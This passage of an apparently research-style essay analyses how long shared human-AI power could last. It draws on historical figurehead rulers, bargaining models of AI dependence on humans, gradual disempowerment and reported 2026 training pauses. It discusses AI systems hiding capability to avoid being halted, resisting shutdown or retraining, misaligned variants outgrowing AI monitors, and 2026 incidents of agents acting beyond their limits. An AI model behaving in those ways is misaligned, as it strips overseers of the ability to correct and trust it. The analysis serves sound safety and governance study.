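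The economists Clark and Cummins used rare surnames to follow English families of all kinds from 1858 to 2012. They found that wealth was still correlated between relatives five generations apart, and estimated that each generation inherited 70–75% of its parents' advantage or disadvantage, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a family with 100 times the typical wealth could expect five to seven times the typical wealth after three generations and two to three times after five. The decline is slow enough for grandchildren to live well, though it still removes most of a great fortune.

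Other commenters answered that the surviving British nobility is a biased sample. One pointed to the French royal family and the Qing dynasty as counterexamples. Another noted that Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, about 2% of the population, while England and Scotland had only 322 peers in 1707. Most noble families had far less wealth than a British duke, and few of their descendants live on rent from land today.

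When China's last emperor, Puyi, abdicated in 1912, the new republic guaranteed in writing that he could keep his title and household and receive a large annual payment. The payments soon fell behind, and the guarantee lasted only 12 years, until the warlord Feng Yuxiang took Beijing in 1924 and expelled Puyi from the palace. In Russia, the Bolsheviks killed the former tsar and his children 16 months after he gave up the throne.

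Duvenaud concedes that people might keep "some small rent forever" and says he has no decisive argument against it. The Japanese court shows that a small income can last for centuries if it costs the stronger party almost nothing and the recipient remains useful. Puyi's income was a much larger burden on a poor government, and few people in power had any use for him.

A different reply is that AI could remove one of the aristocrats' main problems, which was that they knew less than their managers. A commenter argued that if AI systems reliably served their owners, it would be as though a matching share of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching the aristocracy. This depends on whether people can make AI systems loyal without making them less competitive, which landowners did not achieve with their estate managers.

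Even aristocrats who saw the danger had little reason to resist together. Another commenter noted that many of them profited from industry and some became industrialists. An aristocrat could do well while the class lost its dominance. People who profit from AI have the same reason not to resist it.

### Famous cases and mortal guards

The four orders can show how a weaker party kept its title, but not how often this happens. Historians remember the Merovingians and the Japanese emperors partly because they lasted so long as figureheads. Suppose that 5% of the remaining figurehead rulers lose their title each year, and that only those who last at least 50 years become well known. About 8% would become well known, and they would last 70 years on average, compared with 20 years for all figurehead rulers. The Ayyubids are famous despite their quick end, but mainly because the mamluks who replaced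 them ruled for so long.

The deaths of the rulers' opponents often gave the weaker party its best chance. Chilperic II could challenge Charles Martel because Pepin of Herstal had died in 714 and his family was fighting over the succession. Childeric III owed his throne to the revolts that followed Charles's death, and al-Muqtafi acted when Sultan Mas'ud died. AI systems need not die or leave quarrelling heirs, but developers do replace them with newer versions. Each replacement could give people a similar chance, as long as people still decide what the new version will be like.

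Turkish guards and Japanese warriors also lived in the society whose ruler they controlled and ate the same grain as everyone else. Most shared the ruler's religion or at least ruled people who did, and their pay came from taxes that civilian officials collected. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories would need none of this. It might still value a human title if other people or rival AI systems with real power respected it, but otherwise its position would be closer to Hülegü's than to the caliph's guards'.

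## Bargains between humans and an AI that still needs them

An AI that still needs people to run its power stations and chip factories has to leave them enough to keep doing so. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when this dependence leaves people better off than they were before AI existed. In biology, "mutualism" means a relationship that benefits both partners.

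### What each side needs

Mohseni's model has two parties, humanity and the AI systems in use at the time, and one unit of resources for them to divide. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. This is the pre-AI baseline. AI raises s, which lets people reach the same welfare with less. The share that restores them to the baseline, x_h, is 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people can live as well as before on a tenth of them.

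The AI behaves as if it had a goal of its own. Its output is proportional to its share of the resources and to its capability, κ. But it reaches full output only if people get at least a share x̄ of the resources, which keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, its output is multiplied by its independence, θ. An AI with an independence of 0.2 would lose four-fifths of its output without human help, so its dependence, 1 − θ, is 0.8.

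### The most an indifferent AI would give

Suppose the AI puts no value on human welfare. If it works without people, it keeps all the resources but produces only κθ. If it leaves people a share x that is at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). Cooperation pays if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ

People are better off than before AI only if x is above x_h. A share that satisfies both sides therefore exists only if

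θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Capability doesn't determine whether the exchange lasts, because it multiplies the AI's output by the same factor with or without people. Making an AI a thousand times more capable does not end the exchange if its independence stays the same. How the two sides bargain doesn't matter either, because above a certain level of independence no split would benefit both.

With s = 10, x̄ = 0.05 and θ = 0.2, both sides are better off if people get any share of the resources between 10% and 80%. With θ = 0.93, the AI would give up at most 7%. People need 10% to be as well off as they were before AI, so even the best deal would leave them with about 80% of their pre-AI welfare.

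That example also counters a common argument from comparative advantage. A party that is worse at everything can still sell its labour if the other party's time is worth more elsewhere. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), and expect comparative advantage to keep people useful to AI systems for longer than many assume. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage only guarantees a dependence above zero, while people need one above x_h. The economics writer Noah Smith expects plenty of well-paid work for humans, but he allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, it might be profitable to starve people and use the energy they would have used to make more AI.

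Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, which put the host in control of them. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the work it had needed them for. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them. Mohseni concludes that a weaker partner survives if the stronger one still needs it or controls its reproduction. People whose reproduction was controlled by an AI might survive for a very long time, but they would hold no real power and so would no longer be part of a mixed order.

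### Costs that people can impose

People also have leverage if they can do damage, for example by cutting off electricity or destroying data centres. Let γ be the output the AI would lose to such damage if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce. An indifferent AI will then accept a human share of up to 1 − θ + γ. Even a fully independent AI would leave people above their baseline if γ were greater than x_h.

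This protection fades if AI systems become more productive and people's ability to do damage does not keep up. Suppose γ starts at 0.4 and people need a share of 0.1. If the AI's capability quadruples while the absolute damage people can do stays the same, γ falls to 0.1 and no longer protects them. Capability matters here, although it cancelled out of the condition for exchange.

Mohseni does not call an arrangement mutualism if it rests only on threats, because the AI would be better off without people. Such an arrangement could still be a mixed order, since people who can seriously harm the AI's interests hold real power.

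### From dependence to a lifetime

The model does not estimate how long the exchange would last. Mohseni proves the condition for exchange but only assumes that the AI's independence from humans will rise as AI improves. Independence would reach 1 with AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for people keep appearing instead, the AI's dependence on humans could continue indefinitely, and so could the exchange.

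To get a lifetime in years, we have to assume how fast dependence falls. Suppose it starts at 0.8, with s = 10 and x̄ = 0.05, so that people need a tenth of the resources. Dependence falls to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1, and after these three halvings no share can benefit both sides. The exchange ends after 9 years if each halving takes 3 years, and after 90 if each takes 30. These figures only illustrate the calculation, because nobody has measured the dependence of AI systems in this sense or how fast it is falling. In general,

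latest end = halving time × log₂(starting dependence / max(x̄, x_h))

if x̄ and x_h stay constant. The halving time matters much more than the starting point. Starting from complete dependence instead of 0.8 would add only about a year in the fast case.

One objection to Mohseni's argument is that economic growth will shrink the share of resources people need to live as well as before. Suppose that in the fast case s also doubles every 6 years. The exchange would last 18 years if x_h were the only limit. But the AI must also leave the 5% that keeps human work going, so the exchange ends after 12 years, when the AI's dependence falls to 5%. Growth therefore adds 3 years, and further growth would add nothing unless human work also came to need fewer resources.

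### Why the benefit could end sooner

All these dates are upper limits. The condition only establishes that some share would benefit both sides, and they may agree on a different one. In a bargain, each side can count on what it would get if talks failed. For people, this could be less than they had before AI, because they might lose a fight or be outbid for land and energy. Mohseni uses δ for the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people would lose if talks failed, and p, between 0 and 1, for the AI's bargaining power, which includes advantages such as patience and speed. The two sides then choose the share that maximises the product of their gains relative to failed talks, weighted by bargaining power. This is a version of the mathematician John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem.

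As p approaches 1, people get only enough to keep them working or what a breakdown would leave them, whichever is more. In the example with s = 10, a 5% share gives them a welfare of 0.39, or 62% of the baseline. If a breakdown would cost them half their pre-AI welfare, they would accept that share even from an AI that could produce nothing without them.

For other values of p, the same equations give the dependence at which people fall back to their baseline, provided x_h is at least x̄:

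x_h × (1 + 1.72 × δ × p/(1 − p))

The table applies this to the example, with p and δ held constant.

| Assumptions | Years if dependence halves every 3 years | Years if it halves every 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Latest possible end | 9 | 90 |
| Latest possible end if s doubles every 6 years | 12 | 120 |
| s = 10, δ = 0.5, p = 0.5 | 6 | 63 |
| s = 10, δ = 0.5, p = 0.8 | 3 | 26 |
| s = 10, δ = 0.5, p = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

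In the last row, people are worse off from the start than they were before AI, even though the AI would lose 80% of its output without them.

Mohseni's example shows a similar gap. The AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise along a path from 0 to 1, as does the harm that conflict would do to people. A share that would benefit both sides exists until 0.63, but people stop benefiting at 0.27. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. The condition for exchange held in 62.3% of them, but people and an indifferent AI both ended up better off in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

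Competition can make the arrangement end earlier or later. If several AIs bid for human help and don't collude, they raise the human share to as much as 1 − θ, and people keep benefiting until the latest possible date. This somewhat supports the idea that people would keep influence longer among rival AI systems, as caliphs and emperors did among rival warlords. But copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

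The same logic works against people if several groups can supply what the AI needs, because they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have if bargaining broke down. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls the supply of computing. This elite stays above its baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. Everyone else needs a strongly aligned AI to stay above theirs by the time independence reaches 0.5. However, the gap between the two groups at 0.5 comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the elite has more bargaining power and a lower cost of conflict.

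The mixed order could also continue after the benefit ends. An AI with a dependence of 0.1 would still lose a tenth of its output without people, so they would keep some leverage. They might regret having built it, but breaking off relations would leave them even worse off rather than restore their old position.

### Repeated trade and broken promises

Salib and Goldstein are more concerned that one side will attack the other while both still have something to gain from peace. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. Owners gain by shutting down or retraining a system whose goals differ from their own, and the system has reason to resist. The state would support the owner, so the system has reason to disable humanity as a whole. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would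 be better off at peace.

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court would make either side pay for breaking the deal. A contract not to fight would not work, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. They instead expect the value of future trade to deter both sides from attacking.

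That deterrent weakens as the AI's dependence on people falls. If an indifferent AI leaves people a tenth of the resources, cooperation adds 70% of its full output at a dependence of 0.8, 10% at 0.2, and nothing at 0.1. Mohseni therefore argues that legal rights can support trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from defecting. Salib and Goldstein similarly confine their argument to "moderate-power" systems, which people cannot reliably control but which cannot reliably overpower people. They expect such systems to be the norm in the short and medium term, and think that comparative advantage could keep even some superintelligent systems in this group. The two papers disagree mainly about how long this period will last.

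A predictable end would make a bargain less stable. If both sides knew that trade would stop being worthwhile in year 9, neither would have future trade to lose in that year, so each would expect an attack. Each would then have reason to attack in year 8, and by the same reasoning in year 7. Uncertainty about the date helps prevent this, because there is always some chance that trade will continue.

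Mohseni studies a less violent way for people to act early. In a two-period version of the model, people can halt AI development after the first period and keep the current terms. Otherwise, the two sides bargain again when the AI is more independent and has more bargaining power. People will halt development if they expect the new terms to be worse for them. A halt can leave both sides worse off than some later division would. The AI would promise that division, but people have no reason to believe the promise if the AI could break it once it was stronger.

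Theorists of war call this a commitment problem. Salib and Goldstein call the same danger a "Thucydides Trap", after the historian's claim that Sparta went to war because it feared the growth of Athens. They argue that mutually beneficial trade avoids the trap. That is plausible while trade is valuable, but the fear here is about a time when trade is no longer valuable.

The AI's alignment, α, is the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for caring about nothing else. In Mohseni's numerical example, raising α can make people halt more often, unless it comes very close to 1. The example has capability rise from 2 to 100 between the periods, while later independence and bargaining power vary over a grid. With an indifferent AI, people halt at a loss to both sides in 65% of cases. At α = 0.8 the share rises to 86%, because the AI already leaves people all the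 resources in the first period and they have more to lose. It falls to 43% at α = 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

A halt could prolong a mixed order because it stops the AI from becoming more independent of humans, whereas a successful attack would end the order at once. In the model, a halt is assumed to work and last, but a single country or company that kept developing AI could undo it.

People would also need to know when to halt an AI. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by hiding its capability, as long as it loses less by hiding than it expects to gain from being allowed to continue. Aligned and misaligned systems have the same incentive, so a system caught hiding its ability is no more likely than others to be misaligned. Language models do not yet have to conceal anything on this scale, but researchers have shown that these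 models can deliberately underperform on capability tests.

### Care after need has gone

Once an AI is fully independent and people can no longer harm it, only its care for them can keep them above their baseline. If the AI also has nearly all the bargaining power, the alignment required is

α > κ / (κ + s/e)

With s = 10, the requirement is 0.73 for a capability of 10, 0.96 for 100 and 0.996 for 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units used to measure each side's welfare, but for any fixed units it approaches 1 as capability grows.

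This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to its value to people. If s rises as fast as capability, the requirement in the example stays at 0.73. Across the 16,384 parameter combinations, the required alignment is between 0.9 and 0.9999 in 42% of cases when the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability, and in none when it doesn't. People could therefore coexist much more easily with an AI that could have enough of what it wanted. Mohseni argues, reasonably, that almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, but developers might be able to build systems whose goals are not open-ended.

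*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) is more optimistic about AI systems that don't need people. Barnett argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but less useful, because they no longer obstruct the AI's goals. Barnett compares them to hunter-gatherers, who almost never obstruct anyone's goals today.

A critic replied in the comments that a peaceful bargain with a much stronger party can amount to extortion. As people have less to offer and become less risky to fight, they would accept worse terms, until AIs could offer them a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett answered that even extortion would probably not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He expected people to get something like a comfortable retirement, but acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view.

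In Mohseni's terms, Barnett is claiming that δ is close to zero, or that people will share in the new wealth. If δ is zero, people keep their baseline even without leverage. But an AI can make δ positive without hostility or war, by outbidding people for land and energy. Hunter-gatherers are a poor precedent here, because farmers and herders took most of their land without needing to see them as a threat. Barnett considers a similar comparison, to wild animals that die when people clear forests, but doubts that AI systems would treat people this way.

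Mohseni also agrees with Barnett that an AI with satiable goals would give up little by satisfying people who care only about consumption. But people may also value being able to correct the AI. If no amount of consumption would make up for losing that ability, they need an AI that cares enough to accept correction, even if its goals are satiable.

### A tipping point among AI systems

Care for people can disappear from a population of AI systems even if no system changes. Suppose variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share x_a of its resources and keeps 1 − x_a. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants therefore spread faster than aligned ones if σq is less than x_a. The penalty can also come from developers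 who retire a system or customers who abandon it.

If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they become less reliable as misalignment spreads. Mohseni assumes that q = q₀(1 − z), where z is the misaligned share of the population and q₀ is the detection rate when nearly every system is aligned. The penalty then exactly offsets the advantage of keeping everything when z reaches

1 − x_a/(σq₀)

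This is a tipping point, equal to 0.75 when x_a = 0.1, σ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.5. Misaligned systems die out if they make up less than three-quarters of all the systems, and take over if they make up more.

The aligned population is then metastable, meaning that it stays aligned unless more than three-quarters of the systems become misaligned. If more than three-quarters of them are copies of one model, a single bad update could misalign enough systems to cross that threshold.

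Drift can also remove the barrier. Detection may get worse as AI systems get better at hiding what they do. The table keeps x_a and σ as before and lowers only q₀. It lists recovery time, which is how long a small outbreak of misalignment takes to shrink by a given proportion, relative to the first row.

| Detection rate q₀ | Tipping point | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% misaligned | 1 |
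| 0.25 | 50% misaligned | 3 |
| 0.15 | 17% misaligned | 15 |
| 0.125 | none | no recovery |

Halving the detection rate once lowers the barrier by a third, and halving it again removes the barrier. If the rate halved every 3 years, the barrier would be gone after 6 years.

Slower recovery is a warning sign, as it was for the Pueblo societies. Developers could check whether misaligned variants take longer to disappear after each outbreak, though they could count only the ones they had found. They might also miss the moment when the barrier vanished, because nearly all systems could remain aligned for a long while afterward. At a detection rate of 0.12, just below the critical value, a small number of misaligned systems would at first grow by only 0.4% per unit of time.

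An aligned population is easier to invade when its members leave more resources to people. If aligned variants left people 30% of the resources instead of 10%, the tipping point at the original detection rate would fall from 75% to 25%. One very well-aligned AI cannot make up for the rest, because the systems that give the most also grow the most slowly. Mohseni proves that if AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, and any AI with resources falls below the required alignment, the human share eventually drops to x_h or lower.

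All this assumes that keeping more resources helps a variant to spread. So far, people decide which models to copy and which to retire, which is closer to breeding than to natural selection. People could select for alignment as long as they could recognise it and still made those decisions.

Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the AI population. Detection would then not fall as misalignment spread, and there would be no tipping point. In the example, misaligned variants would die out however common they were at the start, as long as the monitors kept catching more than one in eight of them. Human monitors would have to maintain that rate while the AI systems became more capable than the monitors themselves.

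## The gradual replacement of people in work and government

AI systems could end a mixed order without bargaining or making threats. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on human participation. If firms and governments replace people with AI one task at a time, that dependence disappears, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

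People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions by being needed, since a government that impoverishes its taxpayers soon runs out of money. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has seen a society without it.

### Work, the state and culture

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI could take over the new tasks too. A firm that insisted on human decisions would then lose business to faster rivals. Firms and students would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, so those skills could decline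 before AI could replace them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In the first, people might stay rich while AI systems made a growing share of economic decisions, and official statistics would show a boom throughout. In the second, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also have less reason to fear police and soldiers refusing orders if AI systems did their work.

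Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would disappear with them. AI systems can now produce and pass on material themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite as an example "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists published its conversations, which became training data, and a few lines of prompting can produce similar behaviour in another company's model. However, Sydney became famous because people enjoyed reading about it, so it is weak evidence that culture can spread without a human audience.

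*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face it from AI alone. If these teams outperform people without AI, but the assistants distort their human teammates' judgements, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

### Why one institution may not correct another

Governments could tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies that gained from replacing people could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

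Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most limits on AI to be "stopgaps". The more profit a rule prevents, the more people gain by evading it, and a country that adopts strict rules when others don't may fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Stopgap measures can still make an unstable arrangement last much longer. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that use AI to deal with visible crises and gradually lose the experts who could plan ahead or challenge the AI's decisions. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years without countermeasures and after 25 to 35 years with them. Sahoo stresses that the endpoint is the same, but the extra 10 to 15 years would be a large part of the arrangement's life. These figures depend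 on the simulation's assumptions and are not a forecast.

### Drift with or without a barrier

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an arrangement in which humans and AI share power would erode gradually, with nothing in the way to stop it. No shock is needed, because each replacement of a person by AI benefits whoever makes it. The arrangement would then last for roughly the amount of leverage people can lose before it ends, divided by the rate at which they lose it.

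Suppose people have 40 points of leverage to spare and lose one a year on average, with random variation of about two points from year to year. The order would then last 40 years on average. The table compares it with a metastable order that has the same average lifetime and a constant hazard rate.

| | Steady drift | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending within 20 years | 2% | 39% |
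| Chance of lasting 75 years | 1% | 15% |

Under steady drift, people would have to halve the speed of replacement to double the mean lifetime. In the metastable order, under Kramers' formula, the mean lifetime doubles if the barrier rises by only 0.7 times the noise strength. Better safeguards against shocks would therefore prolong the metastable order considerably but have little effect on the drifting one.

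There may be a barrier to returning to human labour even if there is none to replacing it with AI. A firm that returned would lose money unless most of its competitors did the same, just as a firm in the convention model lost money if it changed its record format alone.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, combine drift and a barrier in a model of human skill. Skill H and the share of work delegated to AI, D, both range from 0 to 1. Skill changes according to

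dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, which requires practice and some existing skill. The second is forgetting, which grows with delegation. People delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own skill, and also when others delegate.

When K is below 1, the model has two stable states. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, and in the other they have no skill and delegate everything. As K approaches 1, the equations imply that the distance from the skilled state to the tipping point shrinks in proportion to 1 − K. In simulations with random disturbances, average skill was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The disturbances tipped most people into dependence before K reached 1.

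The evidence for the mechanism is better than the evidence for the threshold. In one study that Park and colleagues use, after experienced doctors had worked with AI assistance for 12 weeks, their detection rate for precancerous growths without it was 21% lower. But Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate in each field to a single observed decline, which a free parameter can always match. They also estimated GPT-4's K at 0.86 in March 2023, just past their threshold of about 0.85. They based that estimate on exams and short programming tasks, which probably overstate how much of a professional's work the model could do.

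Steady AI progress can replace people gradually or suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) proves that the outcome depends on the shape of the production function, which relates a firm's inputs to its output. In one case, firms mix people and machines and reduce the human share continuously. In the other, each firm uses only people or only machines, and the human-only firms disappear all at once when machines become cheaper. An economy of the second kind could show little replacement until just before it lost most of its human jobs.

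### How fast dependence is changing

Two series show how quickly AI is spreading, though no statistic measures how much an economy depends on people in the sense used here. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, estimated in September 2026 how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads". The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Time from latest figure to 90% on an S-curve |
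|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | under 6 months |
| US firms using AI | about 18% (November 2025) | about 22% (July 2026) | about 9 years |

The values in the last column are based on the assumption that each share follows a logistic curve, as the adoption of new technologies often does. They show how much the speeds differ, but two data points are too few for a forecast. Rounding in the Census figures alone could change the nine years to anywhere from seven to twelve.

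The two series also measure different things. Anthropic's figure covers one company's research, and "leads" still means working under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error the models share could affect the whole series. The Census figure is the share of firms that use AI, not the share of work AI does. A firm that uses AI to draft letters counts as much as one that has automated most of its operations, so 90% adoption would not mean that firms had replaced 90% of their workers.

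Claude reportedly writes a far larger share of Anthropic's own code than of public code. The company's figure for its own code is 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and over 90% in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's programming tool produces 4.5% of public code submissions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. Part of the gap reflects Claude's market share, since programmers elsewhere also use rival tools.

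An AI that writes most of the code can still depend on people to review it. At Anthropic, human review of the code has become the bottleneck. If review originally took 20% of the time needed to produce a program, making every other step instantaneous would speed up the work only fivefold. Reviewers therefore keep a lot of leverage while doing a small share of the work, but the bottleneck also gives the company a strong reason to automate review next.

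Outside the laboratories, the trend is less clear. Anthropic reported that in November 2025, users of its chat service worked with Claude on tasks more often than they handed tasks over. Its previous report had found the opposite. Use was also concentrated, with the ten most common tasks making up 24% of the total.

The gap between automating AI research and automating the rest of the economy matters because people could lose different kinds of influence at different times. They can disrupt AI systems as long as any essential part of the supply chain needs human workers, so that leverage lasts until the slowest essential sector is automated. Their influence over what the next AI systems will be like may last only as long as people lead the research. If laboratories automated research in 2 years and electricity companies took 20, people in year 10 could still cut the power to AI systems but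 might no longer understand them. The gap could shrink, because more capable systems may be easier for ordinary firms to adopt.

The Decoder describes a future in which people still set the direction, but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Anthropic sees itself on this path. The result would still be a mixed order, but far fewer people would hold the human side's leverage. As in the convention model, fewer people would then have to give way at the same time for the order to collapse.

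The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, gives a 40% chance that between 2030 and 2040 people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. If that risk is spread evenly over the decade, the hazard rate is at least 5% a year, which implies a mean life of 20 years or less. Critch's estimate is a personal judgement, and the slow growth in the Census figures is some reason to expect the process to take longer.

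### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In 2026 AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the limits their developers had set, in some cases reaching other organisations' computers. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent again went beyond its limits during training. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

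These pauses show that developers could still stop their own training and were willing to give something up to do so. They are some evidence for a barrier, because the companies acted to counteract a disturbance, which nothing does in a purely drifting order.

These pauses are weak evidence about harder cases. Three successes are consistent, at a 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 63% per attempt. The companies were also stopping work they controlled, and they lost weeks of progress. A government that wanted to switch off AI systems running its hospitals and power grid would lose much more, and systems capable of resisting might do so. The first pause also did not prevent another incident.

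A pause by one developer may not slow replacement much either. If gradual drift determines how long the arrangement lasts, stopping all progress for two weeks extends it by two weeks. If only one company pauses training, the gain is smaller, because its customers keep using existing models and its rivals keep training new ones. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. Such a mechanism would address the problem of rivals.

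Pausing the use of AI might restore more human influence than pausing its training. In Park and colleagues' simulations, periodic AI failures raised human skill 2.7-fold because people had to practise again. The 2026 pauses mostly left deployed systems running, so most users got no such practice.

### Property, votes and organised resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that speeds up replacement but omit feedback that slows it, such as workers' resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Laws also differ between the United States, the European Union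 and China, so the speed of replacement may vary between them.

If resistance grows as people lose ground, it pushes the order back towards its earlier state, which creates a barrier. But Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI surveillance to prevent protest. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. People have the best chance of resisting while the state still needs human police and soldiers, but they may not yet have lost enough to want to resist.

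Jedlička also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before such AI exists. Replacement might proceed quietly for years or decades and then end in sudden unrest. The unrest could restore human control or destroy what remained of it, depending on who won.

Property law could let people keep some influence even if they no longer work. If people own the companies that AI systems run, they can receive the profits and decide how to spend them, as many shareholders who know little about their companies do today. The decline of landed aristocrats suggests that people shouldn't rely on ownership alone, though the aristocrats' descendants often stayed rich. Someone also has to enforce property rights, so this protection depends on how much control people keep over the state.

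Voting doesn't depend on being economically useful. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many democracies, although most no longer work. Norway receives large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. But in both cases the state still depends on people to some extent. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and Norway still taxes its citizens and employs them as officials and soldiers.

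People could also choose to stay involved. In Park and colleagues' simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill than the baseline. Sahoo proposes protecting budgets for long-term planning and requiring people to deliberate on the most important decisions. These measures reduce efficiency, so firms and countries that compete closely would probably need to adopt them together.

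AI might make human participation easier. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a report on a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, describes Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that uses citizens' conversations with an AI chatbot to develop laws. Such tools could help voters keep up with faster government, but whoever controlled the chatbot would have some power over what lawmakers heard.

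### The search for stable good outcomes

Since July 2025, researchers have held a series of workshops on what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. The announcement of the first, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, raised the question of which good equilibria are stable, "if any".

The participants did not agree on an answer. David Duvenaud, who helped organise the workshop and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He worried that the event might give the false impression that experts had the problem under control.

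The most direct disagreement was about competition between states. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition can push states to protect their citizens less. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a game-theoretic model in which an equilibrium that preserves welfare can exist under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. Competition between two states is plausible because the United States and China lead in AI, but a third strong competitor might remove the equilibrium.

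The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative groups could survive against groups that put everything into growth. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, notes that Carlsmith discussed how holding any values, such as refusing to do certain things, can be a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two groups start out equal and the one with scruples gives up a fifth of its growth rate. If its rival grows by 5% a year, the group with scruples falls to half its rival's size after about 72 years. If its rival grows by 30% a year, this takes about 15 years. How long such scruples could survive therefore depends heavily on how fast the economy grows.

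A second workshop in December 2025 did not settle the question either. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement of a third in May 2026, still asked whether any equilibria preserve human values that don't help their holders compete. The programme included a talk by David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, on how a pause in AGI development could work. A pause could be useful by prolonging an unstable arrangement, even if it didn't create a stable one.

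## Institutions that AI could enforce

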